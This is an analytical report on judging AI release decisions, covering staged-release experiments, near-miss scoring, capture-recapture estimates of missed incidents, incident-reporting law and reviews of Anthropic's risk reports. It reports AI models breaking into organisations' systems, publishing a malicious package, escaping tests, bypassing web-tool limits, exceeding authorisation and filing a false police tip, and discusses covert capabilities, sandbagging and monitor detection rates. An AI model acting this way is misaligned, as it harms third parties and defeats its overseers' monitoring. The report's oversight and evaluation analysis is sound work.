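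The 2025 epidemic forecasts do not isolate a cause in this way. To forecasters who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, a match by early 2026 would imply surprisingly fast progress in general. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect that progress rather than the ability itself. This could explain why the median estimate was slightly higher if AI passed a test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, although the gap is small enough to be noise. The 0.3% also included some chance that models would pass the test before 2028, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the difference in risk between a world with the ability and a world without it.

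The same caution applies to the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. Governments that require DNA screening may also prepare better for epidemics, so part of the fall may reflect better government rather than screening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked in May and June 2026 about specific scenarios of AI progress, which the institute said would partly identify the risk that rapid progress adds. To estimate the effect of releasing one model, forecasters would have to hold the pace of progress fixed and vary only that release.

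## Collecting evidence after release

Forecasts and tests leave a developer unsure how much a release would add to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Catastrophes are too rare for monitoring the model's use to resolve this uncertainty. Monitoring can show within months whether misuse is growing and how much of it the developer detects, but only if the developer plans the release to measure both.

### Staged release as an experiment

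When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, everyone got each version at the same time. OpenAI saw little misuse, but it had no similar group of people without the model to compare against.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can create a comparison group by staggering access at random. Suppose it has 20 million accounts and gives a new model to a random 2 million of them for three months, while the other 18 million keep the old model. Both groups experience the same news and crime waves and are monitored the same way, so a difference between them probably comes from the model. If the company confirms 60 cases of misuse in the first group and 360 in the second, the rates are 3 and 2 per 100,000 accounts, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce.

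The company can't see what people in the second group do with rivals' models. If some of them misuse those models instead, the comparison overstates how much the new model adds to total misuse.

Many staged releases start with selected partners, as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview did. Partners can report accidents and faults, but they are among the people least likely to misuse a model, so a lack of misuse in the first stage is hardly any evidence of what criminals would do with it.

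Once everybody has the model, the company can still vary its safeguards. It might give half of all accounts a filter that blocks more of the borderline requests, then compare how often people get past each filter and how often each filter blocks legitimate work.

The company also needs to know how much misuse it misses. Staff can open ordinary-looking accounts and carry out scripted misuse without warning the monitoring team. If the monitors catch 30 of 50 attempts, they probably detect about 60% of attempts of that kind, with a 95% interval of 45% to 74%. Real attackers may hide better, so 60% is probably too high an estimate for real misuse.

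An invented plan for such a release might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the model | What the company measures | When it pulls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six weeks | Vetted security firms | Accidents and faults that partners report | An accident affects an outside system |
| Next three months | A random 10% of accounts | Misuse compared with the waiting accounts; share of planted misuse caught | Ten serious cases, where the old rate would give five; monitors catch less than half of the planted misuse |
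| After that | Everyone | The same rates under two filter settings; complaints from outside | One user gets working help with a mass-casualty weapon |

### How small a difference the numbers can reveal

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of misuse, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With two groups of equal size, the number of accounts it needs in each is roughly

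*n ≈ 24 ÷ (p × d)*

where p is the share of accounts that misuse the old model during the stage and d is the detection probability. To detect a 20% rise, it has to replace 24 with about 430. If the company catches everything, the numbers are:

| Accounts that misuse the old model | Accounts per group to detect a doubling | Accounts per group to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 430,000 |
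| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 43 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 240 million | 4.3 billion |

A large developer can therefore measure changes in ordinary fraud fairly precisely. If one user in 10 million is planning a mass killing, almost no company could measure even a doubling of that rate, and those users would try hard to keep d low.

### When to pull back

Stopping conditions, like risk thresholds, are harder to explain away if the company sets them in advance. The company can then also calculate how often they would lead it to the wrong decision.

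Suppose a company will pull back if it sees ten or more serious cases where the old rate would give five. If cases occur independently and the true rate has not changed, there is about a 3% chance of reaching that limit. The chance is 54% if the rate has doubled and 93% if it has tripled. Lowering the limit to eight raises the chance of a false alarm to 13% and the chance of catching a doubling to 78%. Eight is the better limit when missing a real danger would do much more harm than a needless pause.

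These figures assume that the company counts once, at the end of the stage. If it checks every day and stops at the first unusual difference between the groups, it will have many more false alarms unless it adjusts for the repeated checks. For the most serious harms, it should not wait for a count.

### Limits on randomising

Unlike patients in a drug trial, the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to take part in an experiment that loosened a filter. A developer should therefore randomise only between settings that it would be willing to give everyone. For biological weapons, that means giving one group extra protection without reducing anyone else's.

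Secrecy is a second problem. Fortune (2026) reported that one restriction in Claude Fable 5 weakened answers without notifying the user, whereas users saw a notice when the model's cybersecurity or biology restrictions applied. Anthropic expected the hidden restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. A company can avoid most of this objection by announcing that its safeguards vary and that any refusal will be visible, without disclosing who has which setting.

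Attackers also make the two groups look more alike than they should. Someone in the waiting group can buy an account in the other group, and a trick for getting past one group's filter soon spreads to people who face the other filter.

Most of these methods do not work once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer then has no group still waiting for access, no usage logs and no way to withdraw the model. A developer planning to publish weights can first offer the model on its own servers and run the experiment there. That experiment will not show what people do with the model after removing its safeguards, which they can do once they have the weights.

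### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored near misses at power plants since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, under its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method:

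1. Plant operators report events that meet legal criteria. A national laboratory screens the reports and drops about 85% of them.
2. For events that could matter, an analyst takes a computer model of that plant, which links combinations of equipment failures to damage of the reactor core, and enters everything that failed.
3. The analyst leaves the remaining equipment at its usual probability of failure, even if it worked on the day.
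4. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage, which is how likely the damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

An event that scores at least one in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least one in 1,000 is a significant precursor. If equipment was broken but nothing set off an emergency, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

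In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina shorted out during a storm and the plant lost its outside power. The emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to close, so one of them could not supply its part of the plant. Operators fixed the problem after 2 hours and 25 minutes, and the core was unharmed. The regulator put the probability of core damage, given these failures, at two in 1,000. A 2% chance that the other generator also fails and a 10% chance that nobody then restores power in time would give that figure, though the actual model covers many more combinations.

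The score depends on how close the plant came to an accident, so an event counts even if luck prevented one. One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual reports lists 149 precursors over a decade in which no American reactor suffered core damage. The last significant one was in 2002, when inspectors found cracks and other degradation at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

Analysts can add the scores to estimate the risk across the industry. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes this as the programme's main purpose. Ten events scored at one in 1,000 each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would suggest about one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the plant models and leaves out any kinds of accident the models don't include.

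The programme also has safeguards against biased findings. The commission keeps it independent of the staff who license reactors. A second analyst checks every evaluation of a potential precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to challenge a finding, and the commission publishes the detailed analyses.

### A near miss with a model

For AI misuse, the equivalent event might be a user who gets past a model's safeguards, obtains correct instructions for a hard step in making a pathogen, and then loses the account. An analyst would treat the completed steps as certain and estimate the rest. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user intended mass harm, a 5% chance that such a person would have finished the laboratory work, and a 10% chance that they would then have managed to spread the pathogen. The conditional probability of an attack is

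*0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025*

or one in 4,000. To find how much of this the model added, the analyst would subtract the probability that the same person would have succeeded with other tools.

Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often generators fail, but nobody has such records for would-be poisoners. If each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of three, the estimated probability could be anywhere from about one in 150 to one in 108,000. People also adapt, unlike equipment. The scores would be more useful for ranking events and identifying which single safeguard prevented the most serious ones than for estimating probabilities.

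Developers' reports on misuse supply only part of what an analyst needs. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. To score a case, an analyst also needs to know which steps the attacker completed, what stopped the attack, and what the attacker could have done without the model. Estimating a rate requires the number of similar cases and the number of conversations the company searched, which a selection of striking cases cannot provide.

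The best public material concerns accidents that models caused. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by mistake. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The model obtained credentials from one of these systems, a security company's scanner, and used them to get further into that company's infrastructure. This was an actual break-in and also a near miss for something larger. If PyPI's system had failed and downloads had continued at the same pace, about 360 systems would have run the package within a day.

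Anthropic has since raised its overall rating of the risk from misaligned models because of such incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said the change reflected uncertainty and that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". A published score for each incident would have let outsiders judge how far the rating should have moved.

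### A false tip and 72 days

Near-miss analysis works only on events that somebody notices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, shows that noticing can take a long time. It describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

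On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about the homicide. In the tip, it claimed to recall someone who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

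Anthropic found the false homicide tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police had not known about the tip, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported, and they called the delay unacceptable.

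Other discoveries took longer. In late July, Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, with the earliest break-ins dating back to April. It started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, and then identified all three incidents within two days. In August it found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

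All of this happened in Anthropic's own tests, where nobody was trying to hide and the company had the transcripts. Misuse by customers could take longer to find, because criminals disguise their requests and carry out the harm elsewhere. Victims may report the harm sooner, though the two hacked organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Hugging Face, however, detected and stopped OpenAI's models itself, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*.

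The delays we know about are also shorter than the true average, because incidents that are still hidden don't count yet.

A recent release looks safer than it is because incidents take time to come to light. Suppose that half of all incidents are discovered within 72 days, half of the remainder in the next 72, and so on. If incidents occur at a steady rate from the day of release, the company will know of 13% of those that have occurred after one month, 33% after three months and 53% after six. In the bound 3 ÷ (n × d), d should therefore be the share of incidents that the company would have found by the date of the review. The company can't learn much from a six-week stage if detection takes ten weeks.

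### Estimating what nobody saw

Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of incidents if two sources look for them separately. Ecologists use the method to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a company's monitors find 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the monitors' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, the total is

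*40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100*

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents. Of the estimated total of 100, the other 42 are on neither list, so the combined detection probability is 58%. The estimated total is rough because the overlap is small, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 65 to 130 incidents.

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false. Clumsy attackers are easy for everyone to spot, and researchers may learn of an incident from the company. Let θ be the odds that the researchers find an incident the monitors found, divided by the odds that they find one the monitors missed. If x is the number nobody saw, then

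*θ = (12 ÷ 28) ÷ (18 ÷ x), so x = 42 × θ*

because 28 incidents are on the monitors' list alone and 18 on the researchers' list alone.

| Relation between the sources | θ | Seen by neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to find different incidents | 0.5 | 21 | 79 |
| Independent | 1 | 42 | 100 |
| They tend to find the same incidents | 3 | 126 | 184 |
| They find largely the same incidents | 10 | 420 | 478 |

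Analysts can't calculate θ from two lists, because the calculation requires x. With a third source, they can estimate how strongly each pair overlaps, but they still have to assume something about incidents missing from all three. If there were another 1,000 incidents that no source could detect, such as a state's secret uses of an open-weight model, the counts would not change and the estimate would still be 100.

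The estimate also depends on correctly matching reports of the same incident. If analysts fail to match three of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Such mistakes are more likely when reports leave out names and details.

Anthropic's search of its own tests resembles this method. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan and review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. The formula gives a total of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, so Anthropic appears to have missed none.

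However, a scan that catches only 47% of break-ins would still find all four 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out that the scan misses about half. The searches were also related, since both looked for internet access, and both could have missed a break-in that left no recognisable trace of such access. The actions in Anthropic's October report were less severe, so they don't contradict the result, but they do show that a search covers only the kinds of incident it was designed to find.

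Public incident databases seldom provide a second independent source. For example, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated September 1 and covers events between April and July, all of which Anthropic had already made public. A database that draws on news coverage of companies' disclosures will overlap almost completely with those disclosures, and the formula will then give an estimate of close to zero missing incidents.

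### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings explains. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

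The definition covers only stolen weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the scale of a catastrophe under the law at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most near misses fall outside this definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did too. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

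The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). If the false police tip had qualified, Anthropic could have gone 72 days without noticing it and still met the deadline. Such a deadline encourages companies to report promptly but gives them no reason to look for incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing. That requirement would address part of the problem. In November, the state published its own recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

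SB 53 reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The exemption keeps trade secrets and details useful to attackers confidential. It also prevents outside researchers from matching the reports with other sources, so the state would have to do the capture-recapture analysis itself.

In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines that start when the developer learns of the model's involvement:

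- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. These systems include software that screens job applicants. The EU rules cover much smaller harms than California's. But the Act counts an event as a serious incident only if harm has occurred, so an attack that a safeguard stopped in time will usually go unreported.

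On the day of Anthropic's October report, US officials said that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. This should help victims who haven't noticed an incident, but a company can notify them only after it learns of the incident itself.

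### When reports go up

A rise in reports can mean more harm, better detection or stricter rules, because

*reports = incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports*

Suppose a company's incidents fall from 100 to 80 a year while better monitoring raises the share it notices from 20% to 50%. If the company reports every incident it notices, its reports double from 20 to 40. Anyone who treats the number of reports as a measure of danger will conclude that the company has become more reckless, and a company that expects this reaction has a reason to stop looking for incidents.

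The break-in that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had happened in January, before the three it disclosed in July, so its disclosures in July, September and October do not by themselves show a worsening trend. The company has also begun monitoring more closely. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, so the company will now record attempts it might have missed in the spring.

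To separate the causes, a company can count incidents by the date they happened and divide each period's count by the number of conversations or test runs in that period. It can then run its newest search on old transcripts. If the search finds as many incidents per million transcripts in last year's records as in this year's, the rise came from better detection. The company can also plant examples of misuse and check whether it catches a larger share than before, which would show that detection has improved. Incidents that were always hard to miss, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, are the most useful for comparison. If those also become more frequent, better monitoring is unlikely to explain the rise.

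## Reviewing the reasoning behind a decision

Evidence collected after release can improve later decisions, but it seldom settles whether the decision to release was sound. A reviewer can still judge how the developer reached that decision. To do so, the reviewer needs a record of the developer's reasoning and access to evidence that the developer may prefer to keep private.

### Going back to the day of the decision

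The reviewer first establishes the date of the decision and collects the information the developer had that day, including test results, forecasts, staff objections and the decision record, if there is one. The reviewer keeps anything learned later in a separate file. For each important fact the developer lacked, the reviewer asks whether the developer could have learned it in time with reasonable effort.

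In August 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and had downgraded a safety verdict it gave itself in February. Someone reviewing the February verdict should not assume that Anthropic knew the filters were off. But a company can check whether a filter is on by sending a forbidden request through each route to the model. If nobody did this, the February reasoning was flawed, even if Anthropic believed the filters were on.

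People let results sway their judgment of a decision even when they think results shouldn't count. Because of this outcome bias, telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is not enough. The simplest remedy is to review the decision within weeks, before anyone knows how it turned out. For an older decision, an assistant can remove the names, dates and results from the file and mix the file with others. No one can disguise a case as famous as GPT-2, but reviewers can ask of each criticism whether they would have made it if the opposite had happened.

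Four questions cover most of what a reviewer needs to ask:

| Question | A good sign | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer compare alternatives? | It estimated the effects of delay, restricted release and internal use. | It analysed only the option it chose. |
| Did it look for evidence against its conclusion? | Someone with time and access tried to prove the conclusion wrong. | Every test was one that the model was expected to pass. |
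| Did it state its uncertainty? | It gave ranges and named the assumptions that mattered most. | It gave one number, or called the model "safe". |
| Could a finding have reversed the decision? | It named such a finding beforehand, and its tests had a fair chance of producing it. | It announced the launch date before testing began. |

Suppose a company promises to withhold a model if it gives even one harmful answer to 520 test prompts. If the model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100,000, the test has only about a 0.5% chance of stopping the release.

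The same questions apply to a decision to restrict a model. A company that withholds a model should have looked for evidence that the model was harmless, and should be able to name a result that would have led to its release.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear and railway operators write them for regulators. The writer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence a reviewer can check. A developer might claim that a model adds little risk of a biological attack because it can't help with a necessary step, or because its safeguards stop anyone who asks for that help.

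How much confidence the claims justify depends on how they fit together. If a case needs eight independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the case has only a 66% chance of holding. If either of two independent claims is enough and each has a 90% chance, the case fails only 1% of the time. But claims often share an assumption. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests could make its abilities look weaker and its safeguards look stronger, which would put the true chance of failure well above 1%.

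Many people doubt that safety cases suit AI. A safety case describes a particular system. A nuclear reactor changes slowly enough for that description to stay accurate, but AI developers replace their models every few months and give existing models new tools in between. An argument that a model is safe as a chatbot may not hold once the model can edit the company's code.

A developer can reduce this problem by listing the changes that would invalidate each claim and repeating the relevant tests whenever one occurs. It can also review all its models and safeguards together at regular intervals. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than reviews of one model at release. Anthropic's policy now provides for a risk report every three to six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Periodic reviews still involve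 delays. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered its models as of July 15, and METR's first review of it came out 97 days after that date.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026, has much of the structure of a safety case. One of its main sections covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers how Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 might use their access inside an organisation to cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code or copying themselves to outside computers.

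The argument treats the expected harm from each kind of misalignment as a product:

*expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that nothing stops it*

Anthropic then argues that at least one of these factors is small for each kind:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stops it | Will safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
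|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Uncertain | Low expected harm, allowing for the chance that it exists | Likely |

To address what the table leaves out, Anthropic also argues that it has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately training a model to be harmful.

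Most of this depends on the first of Anthropic's eight claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, a lack of observed misbehaviour would be little evidence of good aims. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests would be weaker evidence for the same reason.

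The argument about safeguards has a chain of its own. A harmful model would probably make several attempts, some of them where Anthropic monitors it. The monitors would probably notice at least one, and Anthropic could then act. If a model makes k independent attempts and the monitors catch each with probability d, then

*chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ*

If a model makes ten attempts, monitors that catch 30% of attempts will catch at least one 97% of the time, while monitors that catch 10% will do so only 65% of the time. But if the model uses the same blind spot every time, ten attempts may be no easier to catch than one.

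In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", mainly because recent incidents had made it less certain. The report also lists reasons why the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It does fairly well on two of the four questions above, because Anthropic stated its uncertainty and events could change its conclusion. But a risk rating doesn't compare options, so to judge the decision to use Model 2 inside the company, a reviewer would also need to know what Anthropic would have lost by not using it.

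### Accepting the rating and rejecting the case

In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

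The reason a risk rating is low determines how long the rating will last. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic act of sabotage, a 20% chance of trying if it can, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable of the sabotage and the other numbers stay the same, the risk rises to 5%. Suppose instead that the first model is certainly capable but the safeguards fail only 0.5% of the time. The risk is again 0.1%, and it stays there for the next model if that model is no more likely to try and the safeguards work equally well against it. A company could truthfully publish the same rating in both cases, but only in the second would it have much reason to expect the rating to hold for the next model.

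METR had read an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring lowers d in the formula above, which affects one of the main steps in the argument. Someone with only the public version could not have discovered this.

METR had judged the conclusion separately from the argument in two earlier reviews, both about Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour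 and the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. A few weeks without a catastrophe are almost no evidence about a rare risk. The lack of dramatic demonstrations is better evidence, because many users test what a new model can do and publicise anything impressive.

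The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey about how people used the model, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Such a mistake matters in a small survey. Even if none of 15 people say that a model could do a colleague's job, as many as 18% of all staff could still think so.

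METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anyone deciding what to do with Opus 4.6 in May should have used all the evidence, but an assessment of Anthropic's original reasoning should exclude what arrived later. By that standard, METR's review reflects poorly on the reasoning.

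In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR also said the public report understated how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In both autumn reviews, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public evidence.

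### A standard that outsiders can't see

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

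OpenAI named the behaviour that led it to hold back the model, and the trade-off is plausible, since a model that tries harder to finish a task may also try harder to get around an obstacle someone put there on purpose. The decision also suggests that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's tests can do this if it has never held a model back.

The statements that CBS News quoted included no threshold or scores. They also did not show whether OpenAI had set the standard before testing the model, whether it had considered releasing the model to a few users, or whether its own staff would keep using it. Without this information, a critic can't tell a careful decision from an overly cautious one, or from a decision to hold back a disappointing product.

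A few figures would have helped. Suppose OpenAI had announced that the model exceeded its permissions in 60 of 5,000 test tasks, or 1.2%, against a limit of 1% fixed in June. A reader could calculate that the true rate might be between about 0.9% and 1.5%, so the model might have met the limit. They could then ask whether the harm from such overreach justified holding the model back on uncertain evidence. Publishing these figures would give an attacker little help, as long as OpenAI kept the test tasks secret.

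### Following a rule and deciding well

A reviewer who can't judge a decision directly may check whether the company followed its own rules. This check may settle little, as a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview illustrates.

In early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, required the company to publish a discussion whenever it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. The discussion had to explain how the model changed the report's analysis. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days if it determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, gave some partners access weeks before announcing it, and published the discussion with the announcement on April 7.

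Critics argued that the discussion was late because the partners' access already counted as a public deployment. Others replied that "public" naturally means open to the general public, which Mythos Preview never was in this period. The critics pointed out that Anthropic's documents appeared to treat the April release as a public deployment, even though it was also limited to selected organisations. If giving the model to about 40 more organisations counted as public, it was hard to see why giving it to the first partners did not.

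The 30-day rule was even less clear. Anthropic wrote that the overall risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and people could reasonably disagree about whether such an increase was "significant". The policy also set no deadline for deciding this, so a company could use a model for months before deciding and still publish on time.

The critics have the better argument about the partners' access, but the second charge remains unproven. Neither conclusion settles whether Anthropic was right to give the partners access, because the timing of its published analysis doesn't determine whether the analysis or the decision was good.

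If the deadline was missed, that still matters to a reviewer, because an analysis published before a decision can't have been written afterwards to justify it. One critic also argued that a company that fails to follow a simple checklist is less likely to manage harder judgements. Such a failure is weak evidence about the organisation, but reviewers should still examine the decision itself.

Developers write their own deployment rules and can change them. thezvi called the third version of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A company that follows such a policy has been consistent, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the policy was any good.

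### Good paperwork and bad judgement

A team that knows what reviewers look for can produce it even after deciding to release a model. It can add a page of alternatives, invite an objection it knows how to answer, and name a condition for stopping that will never arise.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, shares this concern. He resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that the problem went deeper than specific rules, to the companies' culture.

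Reviewers can make this kind of pretence harder by comparing the documents with what people did. They can check whether a bad test result ever delayed a launch, interview staff who disagreed, and read early drafts to see whether the conclusion came before the evidence. Admissions that embarrass the company are also useful. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed, among other failures, that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. These admissions make Anthropic's report more credible, but they also reduce confidence in the company's operations.

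Commercial motives complicate the review because they can favor either releasing a model or restricting it. Releasing a model brings in revenue and can impress investors before a share sale. Restricting one can attract publicity, save scarce computing power and keep a research advantage inside the company. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company had probably given up a significant part of its lead by holding back Mythos-class models. Amodei also acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for such choices, and thezvi thought that other considerations had forced the decision in several cases.

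A company's motives indicate where to look for errors in its argument, though they don't make the argument wrong. When the company gains from release, reviewers should look hardest for dangers it has underestimated. When it gains from restriction, they should check whether it has exaggerated the danger or ignored what users lose. They can also compare the evidence it requires for each kind of decision. A company that accepts a brief internal test as grounds for release but demands years of data before restricting anything is probably choosing its standards to suit its interests.

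### Who reviews the reviewer

Outside reviewers depend on the developer for most of what they see. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that ties like these would disqualify an accountant from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. KSL reported that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

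METR's published criticism is some evidence that it has not been captured, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call the developer's evidence inadequate. But all four of its 2026 reviews accepted Anthropic's overall rating, which could mean that the ratings were right or that METR is reluctant to reject one. As with a red team, the value of its verdict depends on its error rates. If a reviewer accepts 95% of sound ratings and 80% of unsound ones, it is only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a sound rating as an unsound one, so its acceptance is weak evidence of soundness. A sponsor could measure these rates by giving reviewers some reports with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch.

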